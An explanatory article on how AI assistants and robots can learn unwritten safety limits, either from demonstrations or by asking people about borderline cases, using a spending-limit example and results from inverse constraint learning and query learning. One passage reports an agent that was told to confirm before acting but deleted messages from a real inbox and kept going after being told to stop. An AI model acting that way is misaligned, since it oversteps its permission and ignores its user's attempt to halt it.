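# Learning safety limits by asking people about borderline cases or by watching what they do

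## The problem of learning an unwritten safety limit

People who give a machine a task rarely spell out everything it must not do. A household robot should leave the vase where it is, and an assistant with access to a bank account should stop at some point before emptying it, even if nobody says so. A safety limit (robotics papers mostly write "constraint") is a rule that divides possible actions or situations into permitted and forbidden ones. When nobody has written the rule down, a machine can watch, inferring the limit from cases it did not choose, such as records of people doing the job, or it can ask a person whether a particular case would be all right. Roboticists have mostly studied watching and learning theorists have studied asking, while people who build permission systems for AI agents have recently run into the same problem in practice.

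Safety limits can go unwritten because users lack the time, patience or foresight to list everything that matters. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) makes this point, and adds that users may wrongly assume that a machine has common sense. For example, they may expect a robot to know that leaving a door open can let the cat out. Some limits are also hard to put into a formula. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the gap between cars merging on a highway. A short gap is fine in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but dangerous at speed in the rain. A manufacturer also can't write one limit for everybody, because customers want different things. In an example from *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), one customer wants an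 agent to send passport details to a specialist travel service, and another never wants them to leave the computer.

### A spending limit

A purchasing assistant is software that shops and pays for one user. Such products are now ordinary. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) describes agents that put groceries in a cart and pay for them. In this example, the user is happy for the assistant to make small purchases alone but wants a say in large ones. The largest sum the assistant may spend without approval is somewhere between $0 and $1,000. The true figure is $600, but the assistant does not know this, and the user may never have put a number on it.

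Let the price of a purchase be x dollars. The permitted set contains every purchase with x ≤ 600, and the forbidden set contains the rest. "Forbidden" means forbidden without approval; the user might well agree to a $700 purchase if the assistant checked first. Each candidate rule has the form "permit when x ≤ θ", with a cut-off θ between 0 and 1,000, and learning the limit means finding θ. The candidate rules that agree with everything learned so far make up the version space. At the start, it contains every cut-off from $0 to $1,000. Once the assistant learns that $420 is permitted and $800 is forbidden, only cut-offs of at least $420 and below $800 remain.

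That settles whether purchases of $100 and $950 are permitted, but not a purchase of $590, which some of the surviving rules permit and others forbid. A boundary case is a case like this one, close to the line between permitted and forbidden, whose status the learner cannot yet predict. Whether the learner can predict it depends on what the learner already knows. If the assistant finds out that $595 is permitted, then $590 stops being a boundary case, even though it is still just as close to $600.

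Unlike the limit in the example, a real one might depend on the seller or on whether the shop takes returns, and it might change after a bad month. A purchase can also be within the limit and still be a mistake, such as a $40 toaster that nobody wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that people care whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it. It recommends keeping what an agent may do separate from what the user asked for. A machine that has learned a limit may also fail to obey it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. This section covers only the problem of learning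 the limit.

### Two kinds of watching

Suppose a human assistant used to do the shopping, knew the limit and kept to it. The old receipts are demonstrations, which are records of a person doing a task acceptably. They might be for $12, $85 and $420, and none exceeds $600. Now suppose instead that someone picks purchases at random from the household's history, including some that went too far, and the user marks each one "fine without asking" or "should have checked with me". These are labelled cases, meaning cases that a person has judged permitted or forbidden.

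In both situations the learner watches, since it chose none of the cases, but the evidence is very different. Learning theorists have long distinguished the two. In E. Mark Gold's 1967 work on language learning (abstract reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography), a "text" presents only strings that belong to the language, while an "informant" presents strings and says which ones belong. The best-known model of learning from examples, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, is like learning from an informant, because the learner sees random examples of both kinds with their labels. So when a theorist compares "active" learning with "passive" learning, the passive learner usually gets labels, which a robot studying demonstrations does not.

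Results about labelled cases therefore do not carry over to demonstrations. If the household sometimes makes purchases above $600, a random sample of labelled purchases will eventually include one, and its label will lower the top of the version space. Receipts from a careful shopper never do that. The rule "permit everything up to $1,000" fits three of these receipts and would fit any number more. Permitted examples fix some points that the learned rule must permit, but they "give no information about the negative region" (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, 2026), where the learner must still avoid mistakes. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) calls the problem ill-posed because many different sets of limits fit the same expert behaviour.

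It is hard to fix this by collecting forbidden examples as well. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) notes that recordings of violations are scarce because a robot usually runs inside its safe region. Few people would volunteer to produce them on purpose.

A learner can infer something about what is forbidden from demonstrations if it assumes more about the demonstrator. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) defines a demonstration as behaviour that meets two conditions. It satisfies every limit, and its cost is at most 1 + δ times the cost of the best permitted way to do the task, where δ is a known allowance for imperfection. The second condition is an assumption about the demonstrator's competence and aims. Inverse constraint learning relies on it to infer limits from the rewarding options that a demonstrator passed up. *Learning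 Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) needs only the first condition for its safety guarantee. A shopper's receipts, with no record of what the shopper would have liked to buy, also support only the first condition.

### Asking

In a membership query, the learner chooses a case and asks whether it is permitted. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, defined the query for an arbitrary unknown set. The learner names an element and is told whether it belongs to the set. In one of her examples, a learner who does not know the rules of poker presents two hands, and the teacher says whether the first beats the second.

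The purchasing assistant's version would be "May I spend $700 without checking with you?" If the user has no $700 purchase in view, this is also a hypothetical query, a question about a described or simulated situation that nobody has to enter. If a $700 bicycle is in the cart, the same question is about a real decision. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), a later paper by the same researchers as the side-effects work, describes a robot that asks "Can I move box b1 away?" before moving the box, so the human can say no before the box is disturbed.

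The approval prompts that today's agents show users resemble membership queries but differ in two ways. The task determines which cases come up, so the learner can't choose them. The more important difference is that a user who approves a $700 bicycle has agreed only to that bicycle, and hasn't said whether the assistant could have bought it without asking. An assistant that treats every approval as proof that the sum lies within the limit will gradually raise its estimate of the limit past $600, even though the user never told it anything false. Yan's experiment separated standing permission from approval of a single action. Some participants set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for kinds of action such as spending money or deleting things, and where they had chosen "ask", they saw a prompt when the agent was about to act.

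### Two kinds of error

If the assistant settles on a cut-off of $700, it will treat purchases between $600 and $700 as permitted when they are forbidden, an error called false permission. If it settles on $450, it will ask for approval for purchases between $450 and $600 that didn't need it. Treating a permitted case as forbidden in this way is called over-restriction. With a single cut-off, the assistant can make only one of these errors at a time. If the limit also depends on the seller, the assistant can easily make both, by being too permissive with unknown websites and too strict with the supermarket.

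The usual measure of accuracy in learning theory is the probability that the learned rule and the true rule disagree on a random case, which counts the two errors alike. Safety work gives them different weights:

expected loss = a × P(false permission) + b × P(over-restriction), with a much larger than b.

Part of the reason is that the user notices an over-restriction immediately, when the assistant asks a needless question, and can correct it then, but may discover a false permission only on a bank statement, or never. Yan describes the same imbalance in software that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences. A dangerous tool labelled harmless may escape the rule meant to catch it, while a harmless tool labelled dangerous usually causes an unnecessary prompt or block. Records made at the time of purchase only partly solve the problem. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent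 spends your money* (2026) describes a payment protocol whose records can show, in a dispute, what information each participant had, but argues that this does not help a user whose agent has bought something unapproved. When a physical machine makes a mistake, the damage may be impossible to repair. Chou and colleagues insist that a self-driving car must avoid collisions outright and should not weigh them against passenger comfort.

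The most extreme weighting allows no false permissions, as in Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of learning, which Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) revisit in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* The learner receives only permitted examples, but it may ask whether any given case is permitted (a membership query). With high probability, it must output a rule that permits nothing forbidden, though the rule may miss a small fraction of what is permitted. An assistant with a box of receipts and a user it can question is in quite a similar position.

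Whether zero violations is the right target depends on the limit. A $610 purchase against a $600 limit does hardly any harm, and a standard that treats it like a $1,000 purchase is crude. An assistant that is too strict can also do harm, for example by waiting for approval while someone else books the last seat on the flight home.

### Safe and useless

Since false permissions are so much worse, a learner could treat everything unknown as forbidden. Zhang and colleagues start from this policy. Their robot sorts the features of a building into free ones (it may change them), locked ones (it may not) and unknown ones, which it treats as locked. The equivalent in learning theory is the closure, the set of cases that every rule in the version space permits. With receipts up to $420, the closure contains purchases up to $420 and nothing more expensive. As long as the true rule is among the candidates,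 a learner that permits only the closure never makes a false permission.

That proviso matters. If the user's real limit also rules out gift cards, and the assistant considers only price, it will treat $300 of gift cards as permitted and buy them. But widening the set of candidates can make the assistant need approval more often. If any set of sums could be the permitted one, the closure shrinks to the exact sums on the receipts, and the assistant needs approval to spend $419 even though $420 went through last month. How much a cautious learner can do depends on what it may assume about the shape of the limit.

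Even with the right assumptions, a cautious system can fail to do its job. In the later paper by Zhang and colleagues, a robot has to turn off a switch, but every route to it would dirty a carpet, move a box or open a door, and nobody has said whether any of this is allowed. The robot can avoid every unwanted side effect by staying where it is. The paper calls this "trivially safe" and excludes it by requiring the robot to reach the goal. A purchasing assistant with a cut-off of $0 is safe in the same way, because it buys nothing. In milder cases, a cautious plan exists but is slow or expensive. If the user needs a $550 washing machine and the receipts stop at $420, an assistant that can only watch has to wait until somebody buys something more expensive, while one that can ask might have its answer in a few seconds.

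### Four quantities

Whether a question is worth more than another receipt depends on four quantities.

The first is the information in each observation, meaning how far it shrinks the version space. After a receipt for $420, a receipt for $30 adds nothing. The answer to a membership query is a single bit, as Angluin notes, but the learner chooses which price to ask about. A random labelled case gives the same kind of verdict on a price picked by chance.

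Answer noise is the chance that a person's answer differs from the verdict they would give on reflection. A user asked about $640 may picture something they badly want and say yes. If the assistant takes that yes as final, it rules out every cut-off below $640, including the true one, and cannot recover it from later receipts. Demonstrations can also mislead, since the former assistant may once have overspent without anyone noticing.

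Answering questions also takes time and attention. Zhang and colleagues reject asking about every unknown feature because users would find it unbearably tedious. According to earlier research cited by Michael and Roesner, people overwhelmed by prompts often grant more than they should, so their later answers may be less reliable than their first. Learning from records of behavior, such as shopping receipts, demands little of people who were doing the task anyway, but more of those who have to give demonstrations specially.

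The last quantity is the danger of asking the question. Asking about a $900 purchase puts no money at risk, unlike making the purchase to find out whether it is acceptable. But a robot that has to roll up to the top of a staircase before it can ask "is this too close?" has already taken the risk. A description or a simulation avoids that risk if the person can judge from it. Angluin already noted that this can be difficult, because a system asking a doctor to judge an invented tumour must first produce a convincing X-ray of one. Descriptions can also be hazardous. If a laboratory assistant asks whether it may combine two named reagents, anyone who reads the question learns which combination might be dangerous.

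## What safe demonstrations reveal about a limit

A receipt for a $550 washing machine doesn't show whether the shopper could have spent $700. But suppose the assistant also knows that a $700 model was available that day and that the shopper would have preferred it, even at the higher price. If the shopper always buys the best permitted option, the limit must be at least $550 and below $700. Inverse constraint learning makes this kind of inference systematically. It needs no examples of forbidden choices and no questions, but in its usual form it requires knowing what the demonstrator wanted.

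### From a forgone reward to a limit

The learner starts with a known reward, a numerical score for how well the task goes. It computes what an agent would do if it only maximized that reward, and compares this with the demonstration. If the unconstrained agent would have scored higher than the demonstrator, the learner attributes the difference to a limit.

A robot on a grid of three columns and five rows has to get from the middle cell of the left column to the middle cell of the right column. It can step to any of the eight neighbouring cells, and a shorter route earns a higher reward. The true limit forbids only the cell in the centre of the grid. An unconstrained agent goes straight through the centre, a distance of 2. The demonstrator steps diagonally up and then diagonally down, through the cell just above the centre, a distance of 2√2 or about 2.83. The only shorter route consists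 of the start, the centre and the goal. The demonstrator stood on the start and the goal, so those two cells are permitted and the centre must be forbidden.

Each of the 15 cells could be permitted or forbidden, so the version space starts with 2¹⁵ = 32,768 candidate rules. The demonstration shows that three cells are permitted, which leaves 4,096 rules. The inference about the centre halves that to 2,048. The status of the cell just below the centre is still unknown, because a route through it is as long as the demonstrator's, and the demonstrator may have chosen between them at random.

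Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) prove the general version by contradiction in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. They assume that the demonstrator's plan was the best permitted one. If an alternative to part of the demonstration would have earned more reward, counting what the agent could still earn afterwards, and was permitted throughout, the demonstrator could have substituted it to get a better permitted plan. This contradicts the assumption, so any alternative that would have earned more must break the limit somewhere.

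Real tasks have far too many routes to list. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, wrote the problem as an optimisation that later work often adopts. Let π be a policy (a rule for choosing actions), π_E the demonstrator's policy, r the reward, and C the set of candidate limits, each written as a cost function c that charges for forbidden behaviour. J(π, f) is the total of f that policy π collects on average. The problem is then:

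minimise over π: J(π_E, r) − J(π, r)

subject to: max over c in C of [J(π, c) − J(π_E, c)] ≤ 0

The goal is to find the policy that earns the most reward without receiving a larger penalty than the demonstrator under any candidate limit. An algorithm does this by alternating between two steps. It trains an agent to earn as much reward as it can under the current guess at the limit. Then it updates the guess to the candidate limit c that penalizes the agents trained so far the most relative to the demonstrator. On the grid, the first agent cuts through the centre, the next guess penalizes the centre, and the next agent goes around it.

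If C contains every possible cost function, including one for each single cell, the condition stops the agent from entering any cell that the demonstrator never entered. It therefore also penalises an agent that goes around below the centre. Kim and colleagues point out that earlier methods often forbade everything the expert had not done.

### Goals that never push against the limit

Now suppose the robot has to go from the bottom left corner of the grid to the bottom right. The demonstrator takes the shortest route, along the bottom row. Because there was no shorter route to avoid, the learner finds out nothing about the centre or any other forbidden cell. Similarly, if a shopper never wanted anything above $420, their purchases don't show whether higher prices are off limits.

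*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restates a lemma that makes this precise. If an action the demonstrator never takes would have earned more reward than the demonstrator's own behaviour, the learned limit must attach an extra penalty to it. If the action would have earned no more, the learned limit attaches none. The method therefore permits anything the demonstrators had no reason to do. This is harmless as long as the machine has the same goals as the demonstrators, but a machine with a new goal may have a strong reason to take those actions, and the learned limit does not rule them out.

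Kim and colleagues worked out that, to identify the limit completely, a learner would need as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of situation and action. None of the policies could be a mixture of the others, and the limit must have reduced each expert's reward. Even the 15-cell grid, with eight moves per cell, would require about 120 experts. The researchers conclude that full recovery is the wrong goal for realistic problems, and that a learner can do without it if its future tasks resemble the demonstrated ones, though the designer of a general-purpose robot often can't promise that they will.

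### Cautious demonstrators

The opposite failure is to infer too many restrictions. This happens in the first errand if the demonstrator, out of nervousness or politeness, keeps one clear cell between the robot and the forbidden centre. The route then goes up one cell, diagonally to the top of the middle column, and down to the goal in a mirror image of the climb, a distance of about 4.83. Three shorter routes each pass through a single cell between the start and the goal: the centre, the cell above it or the cell below it. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is efficient concludes that all three cells are forbidden, when only the centre is.

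The obvious fix is Chou and colleagues' allowance for imperfection, δ, which counts an alternative as forbidden only if it costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. On the grid, the right value is δ ≈ 0.71, which lowers the threshold to 2.83, so that only the centre is correctly counted as forbidden. But a δ of 1.5 lowers the threshold to 1.93, below the cost of even the straight route, and the learner infers nothing. Choosing δ therefore requires knowing how cautious the demonstrator was, and the demonstration doesn't contain that information.

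When Chou and colleagues recorded people steering a simulated car around an obstacle in 2018, they estimated the probability that each route was forbidden. They treated any route with a cost below 90% of the human's as certainly forbidden, and reduced the probability to zero as the cost approached the human's. The error was the highest in any of their experiments. Zhang, Chou and Chiu recently found a similar problem when they tried to recover the position of an invisible wall from one demonstration by a simulated robot. For a robot called HalfCheetah, the estimate was −2.98 against a true value of −3. For a four-legged robot whose demonstration was further from optimal, it was −2.05, which forbids almost one unit of permitted ground.

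A demonstrator may also keep clear of the limit because going any closer would make crossing it unavoidable. A driver heading at full speed for a tree a metre away has not hit it yet, but can no longer avoid crashing. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under idealised conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers all the states from which failure is inevitable (the "backward reachable tube" of the title). It can't isolate the smaller set in which failure has already happened, because competent demonstrators avoid both sets.

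Qadri and colleagues tested this with two simulated cars avoiding a circular obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations for each. One car could change its speed and heading quickly, and the other had less than half as much control. The learned limit stayed close to the obstacle for the agile car and spread well beyond it for the sluggish one, roughly matching the regions that a numerical solver computed. The sluggish car should avoid that larger region, but an agile robot given the same limit would stay out of places where it would be safe. A robot even less agile than the demonstrator would also be too cautious, because it would add its own stopping distance to a region that already includes the demonstrator's. Qadri and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, collecting demonstrations from several machines and forbidding only what all the learned limits forbid.

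This evidence is about clumsy demonstrators rather than timid ones. Both pose the same problem, because the learner observes a gap but cannot tell how much of it the limit requires.

### How much a learner can prove

Suppose none of this goes wrong, and the demonstrators are perfectly efficient with known goals. Chou and colleagues proved in 2018 that there is still a ceiling on what a learner can establish. Let A be the forbidden region, Δx the furthest that the system can move in one time step, and A_l the set of states that the learner can prove forbidden. Then

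A_l ⊆ {x in A : x is within Δx of the boundary of A}.

When a demonstrator passes up a better route, the learner can infer that at least one state along it is forbidden, but not which one. To identify a particular state as forbidden, the learner must already know that every other state on the route is permitted, including the ones immediately before and after. The forbidden state is therefore at most one step inside the boundary of the forbidden region. If a robot moves at most 10 centimetres per time step, demonstrations of it walking around a pond can prove at most that the outer 10 centimetres of water are off limits. In continuous time, the step length shrinks to zero, so the demonstrations can prove only that the waterline itself is off limits.

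A robot that can't jump has to cross the edge of the pond to reach the middle, so a complete shell would be enough protection. But the learner often gets less than the maximum the theorem allows. If the reward is for short routes, the learner can prove nothing along a long straight side of an obstacle, because no shortcut there passes through just one state of the region. In tasks that aren't spatial, there may also be no shell to cross. For example, a purchasing assistant can go from $400 to $5,000 in a single transaction.

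Chou and colleagues illustrated this limit on a 5×5 grid with a hidden U-shaped obstacle and 2²⁵ (about 33.6 million) candidate rules. After one demonstration, 262,144 rules agreed with the cells that the demonstrator had crossed, and 11,648 also agreed with the shorter routes that must have been forbidden. After four demonstrations, the figures were 256 and 3. The inference from forgone reward therefore eliminated most of the rules that the crossed cells had left open. The last three rules differ over two cells, at least one of which must be forbidden. No task on that grid could show which, because every shortcut through one of the cells also runs through the other. Asking about one of the cells might settle it, because if that cell is permitted, the other must be forbidden.

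To learn about anything beyond the shell, the assistant has to assume something about the shape of the limit. If it assumes a single cut-off, it can infer from $700 being forbidden that $5,000 is too. In another of the 2018 experiments, where a robot would slip on steep ground, the learner assumed that only steepness mattered and recovered the maximum slope exactly from a single demonstration. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, assumed that the limit had a known mathematical form with unknown parameters. That was enough to learn limits in up to 23 dimensions, even when the demonstrator's reward was partly unknown. If the form is wrong, the guarantee fails, as it did with the gift cards. Their *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020)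 instead keeps every limit that could explain the demonstrations and plans routes that weigh safety against efficiency across all of them.

### Many tasks under one limit

If a second errand takes the cautious demonstrator through the cell above the centre, the learner can withdraw its mistaken inference that the cell is forbidden. Errands with different goals also test different parts of the limit. In 2023, Kim and colleagues built a method on this idea. They assumed that the tasks have different known rewards but share one limit, and trained a single cost function on all the demonstrations together.

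Their test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The learner couldn't see the walls, and the robot could walk through them at a penalty for each step. Simulated experts trained with the true walls demonstrated ten tasks, each from a starting point on the left to a goal in the rightmost column. A network that learned from one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Training ten separate networks and taking the average or maximum of their outputs didn't work either. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze.

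They also proved a guarantee for new tasks. The number of demonstrated tasks that it requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate limits, which is encouraging. But the guarantee is about average violations, over new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. It promises little about an unusual errand, where an unwritten limit is most likely to matter. (A learner that could request demonstrations close to the limit would depend less on luck, but it would no longer be just watching.)

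*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses this approach to train safety filters for robots. When there are several demonstrators, one person's detour may reflect personal preference rather than a safety limit. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) therefore groups unlabelled demonstrations by similar preferences and learns a separate reward for each group, along with hard limits that apply to everyone.

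### When the reward is unknown

All of this requires knowing people's rewards, which are seldom available. Lindner and colleagues showed in 2024 that a learner can identify safe behavior without them. Suppose a household's limits restrict weighted sums of average monthly spending, with unknown weights. One shopper averages $300 on electronics and $50 on restaurants, another averages $100 and $250, and both respect every limit. Somebody who alternates between the two habits, averaging $200 and $150, also respects every limit, because the average of two numbers below a ceiling is also below it. The assistant can work this out without knowing the shoppers' preferences or the limits.

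In general, let f(π) be the list of average totals that a policy π produces, one for each feature that the limits might depend on. From demonstrated policies π₁ to π_k, the learner builds the set

S = {π : f(π) = λ₁f(π₁) + … + λ_k f(π_k), with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λ_k = 1}.

Every policy in S is safe, even if the demonstrators were inefficient. If they kept a wide margin from the limit, S is smaller, but the learner still won't permit an unsafe policy. S is also the largest set that such demonstrations can guarantee to be safe, because for any policy outside it, some combination of rewards and limits explains all the demonstrations and forbids that policy. S corresponds to the closure in yes-or-no cases, where learning theory has its own results on permitted examples alone. The averaging applies to totals over whole policies, not to positions. Averaging the positions on a path that passes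 a tree on the left and one that passes it on the right can give a path that runs into the tree.

In 10×10 grid worlds, over 100 random seeds, this method always produced safe policies, and none of the methods based on inferring a reward did. In a simulated road junction, it learned from cars turning left and right and then drove straight ahead safely. It needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. With fewer, the optimiser sometimes found no usable policy within S, and the car fell back on waiting in front of the junction for ever. Kim and colleagues had objected to the approach because a learner confined to mixtures of past behaviour can't generalise much and may do very badly on a new task. That is true, but the alternative relies on a known reward and a well-chosen set of candidate limits. If either is wrong, the learner may permit something it shouldn't.

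### Hiding the limit inside the reward

Lindner and colleagues proved that the simpler approach of replacing the limit with a penalty in the reward can fail, even for a single task. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make the demonstrator's behaviour optimal. Suppose a delivery robot may take a noisy shortcut on at most half of its trips, and the best permitted behaviour is to take it on exactly half. Any reward that makes this mixture optimal must score both routes equally, so taking the shortcut every time is also optimal, even though that breaks the limit.

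When a limit forbids a state outright, a learned penalty can work in the environment where it was learned and fail in another. Yue and colleagues give a small example. One path earns 2 but crosses a forbidden state, and another earns 1 and is safe. The expert takes the safe path. A penalty of 1.1 on the forbidden state explains this choice, since 2 − 1.1 = 0.9 is less than 1. In a slightly different environment, the forbidden path earns 2.1 and the safe path earns 0.9. With the same penalty, the forbidden path scores 2.1 − 1.1 = 1, so the agent takes it. If the agent had instead learned a rule against entering the state, it would still have taken the safe path.

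The penalty's one advantage is in the number of samples needed. Yue and colleagues' bound is smaller for the penalty than for explicit limits by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight that the agent puts on each later step relative to the one before. For γ = 0.9 that factor is 100, leaving other constants aside. The penalty method also learned faster in four small grid worlds. But when the researchers doubled the chance of a random move from 5% to 10% and raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15, the penalties no longer kept the agent out of forbidden cells, while the explicit limits did. With a reward up to 15 times as large, the old penalties were predictably too small, but a machine that moves between jobs will meet changes like that. The guarantee for explicit limits covers only absolute prohibitions, in the region where the old and new limits overlap.

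### Results from 2026

The newest methods mostly try to learn more from the same evidence. Zhang, Chou and Chiu's learner first models how the robot moves, using only safe demonstrations. It then makes small random changes to the demonstrated actions, simulates the results, and treats any variation that would have earned more reward as forbidden. Because the variations are simulated, nobody has to enter a forbidden state. Zhang, Chou and Chiu tested the learner in four simulated mazes, dividing the area shared by the learned and true forbidden regions by the total area the two covered. The average score was 0.71, against 0.43 for the main earlier method, which also had access to recordings that might include violations. On five robot control tasks, violations fell by between 35% and 97% compared with that method. A score of 0.71 still leaves a good deal of the map wrong, and the demonstrations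 came from simulated experts with known rewards.

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) had people control simulated robots from a keyboard and record 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks. The demonstrators had a violation cost of zero on every task. The algorithm, SafeQIL, estimates how likely each state is to belong among the demonstrated ones, without trying to recover the limit itself. It also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than a comparable demonstrated state. The table gives averages over three training runs.

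| Task | Violation cost, agent with no limit | Violation cost, SafeQIL | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, human demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 49 | 34 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle without crossing a boundary | 392 | 29 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Drive to buttons and press them | 299 | 70 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245 | 57 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL cut violations by between 30% and 92%, but it still committed far more than the people it learned from, and on three of the four tasks it also performed much worse than they did. Its button result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation (73) larger than the average. An earlier method that infers an explicit limit did better on the circling task, with a cost of 5, but on the button task it kept its cost down to 35 only by abandoning the task. SafeQIL also learns by practising in the environment, and the violations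 it commits while doing so would be unacceptable on a physical robot.

The improvement was greatest on the circling task, where the unconstrained agent broke the limit most, and smallest on the first task, where it broke the limit least. Four tasks are too few to establish much, but the theory would predict this pattern, because demonstrations reveal the most about a limit when the reward gives the strongest incentive to break it.

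## What query-learning theory proves

Inverse constraint learning has to assume a lot about the demonstrator, but learning theorists have mostly studied a learner that has no information about anyone's aims, only examples and answers to yes-or-no questions. Their main results assume that every answer is correct. People are less reliable than that near a limit, so the results are an upper bound on what a learner could gain by asking them.

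### 599 receipts or ten questions

Suppose the household's purchases have been spread evenly between $0 and its limit of $600, and the assistant knows that the limit is a single cut-off. With receipts alone, the highest cut-off it can safely adopt is the largest receipt. The n receipts divide the range from $0 to $600 into n + 1 gaps with the same average size, so the largest receipt falls short of the limit by an average of

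600 / (n + 1) dollars.

Nine receipts leave a shortfall of $60, and 99 leave $6. To come within $1, the assistant needs 599.

An assistant that can ask questions starts in the middle of the possible range. It asks whether it may spend $500 without checking, and the answer is yes. It then asks about $750 (no), $625 (no) and $562.50 (yes). Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers shrink the original $1,000 to 1,000 / 2¹⁰, or about 98 cents. In this case the limit must lie between $599.61 and $600.59, so the assistant can safely spend up to $599.61. Halving the error again would take one more question, or about 600 more receipts.

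The assistant needs even more receipts if the household rarely makes large purchases. If only one purchase in 100 is above $100, and those few are spread evenly up to $600, the assistant needs about 50,000 receipts to come within $1, while ten questions are still enough.

But coming within a dollar of the limit may be the wrong goal, because a household that rarely spends more than $100 will rarely care what happens at $590. If future purchases resemble past ones, the chance that the next permitted purchase is larger than all of the last 99 is at most 1 in 100, whatever the prices are. To have at least a 1 − δ chance of wrongly holding up no more than a share ε of permitted purchases, the assistant needs about (1/ε) ln(1/δ) receipts. For an error of 1% with 95% confidence, that's about 300. Learning theory normally measures error this way, as a share of future cases, and watching looks much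 better by that measure, as long as the future resembles the past.

### Valiant's model

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave a learner permitted examples and membership queries, and allowed it no false permissions. The examples turn up with whatever frequencies occur in nature, and the answers could come from a human expert or a database of past observations. Let h* be the true set of permitted cases and h the set that the learner ends up permitting. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must achieve

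h ⊆ h* and P(x is not in h) ≤ ε,

where x is a new permitted case from the same source as the examples. The second condition limits over-restriction. The number of examples and questions may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of features that describe a case. Without that condition the problem would be trivial, because a learner could ask about every possible case.

Valiant explained why questions alone aren't enough. If each case has 30 yes-or-no features and the limit permits exactly one combination, a learner that can only ask questions might have to try more than a billion combinations. A single example of a permitted case would show it the right one.

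Questions can show which features of an example mattered. One class that Valiant proved learnable consists of rules that list alternative sets of sufficient conditions. For instance, a household might permit any purchase that is either groceries from a familiar shop, or refundable and under $50. Suppose the assistant has a receipt for $80 of refundable groceries from a familiar shop, paid for by debit card. From this receipt alone, it can permit only purchases that share all of these features. So it removes the features one at a time and asks whether the purchase would still be fine. The household says yes when the purchase isn't refundable and when the payment isn't by debit card. It says no when the purchase isn't groceries and when the shop is unfamiliar. After these four questions, the assistant has recovered the first alternative exactly, and it can repeat the procedure with the next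 receipt that its rule doesn't cover.

Some limits also take too long for any learner to recover, even with well-chosen questions. A secure cipher is easy to compute with the key, but an attacker can't reconstruct it by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. Valiant pointed out that if such ciphers exist, some rules that are easy to apply are infeasible to learn.

### Separate caps

A learner that sees only receipts and must never permit a forbidden case can permit only the cases allowed by every rule consistent with those receipts. This set of cases is called the closure. Whether this approach works depends on how complicated closures can get.

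The usual measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases on which a class of rules can produce every possible pattern of verdicts. Single cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off forbids $100 and permits $200. B. K. Natarajan began the study of learning from permitted examples alone in 1987, and others completed it over the next eight years. As Hanneke and colleagues restate the result, permitted examples alone are enough if and only if the VC dimension of the rules together with all their intersections grows at most polynomially with the number of features. The intersection of two rules permits only what both permit.

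Separate caps pass this test easily. Suppose the household limits the price of a purchase, the number of items in it and the month's total. If one rule allows $600 and five items, and another allows $400 and eight items, their intersection allows $400 and five items, which is a rule of the same kind. The closure of a set of receipts therefore permits any purchase that stays within the largest price, item count and monthly total on record. The assistant goes wrong only if its receipts have missed the top of the range on some cap. With three caps, about 1,230 receipts, or (3/0.01) × ln(3/0.05), are enough for an error of 1% with 95% confidence.

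So watching is enough to learn this kind of limit, although asking questions may still be faster. The assistant could find each cap by repeatedly halving the range it might lie in, while keeping the other two quantities low. At ten questions per cap, that would take 30 questions in all.

### Trade-offs

Many limits instead weigh one quantity against another. Suppose the household is happy with a month's spending when

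w₁ × electronics + w₂ × restaurants ≤ c,

and the assistant knows neither the weights nor the total. On a chart with electronics on one axis and restaurants on the other, the permitted region is everything on one side of a straight line. Mathematicians call such a region a half-plane, or a half-space when there are more than two quantities.

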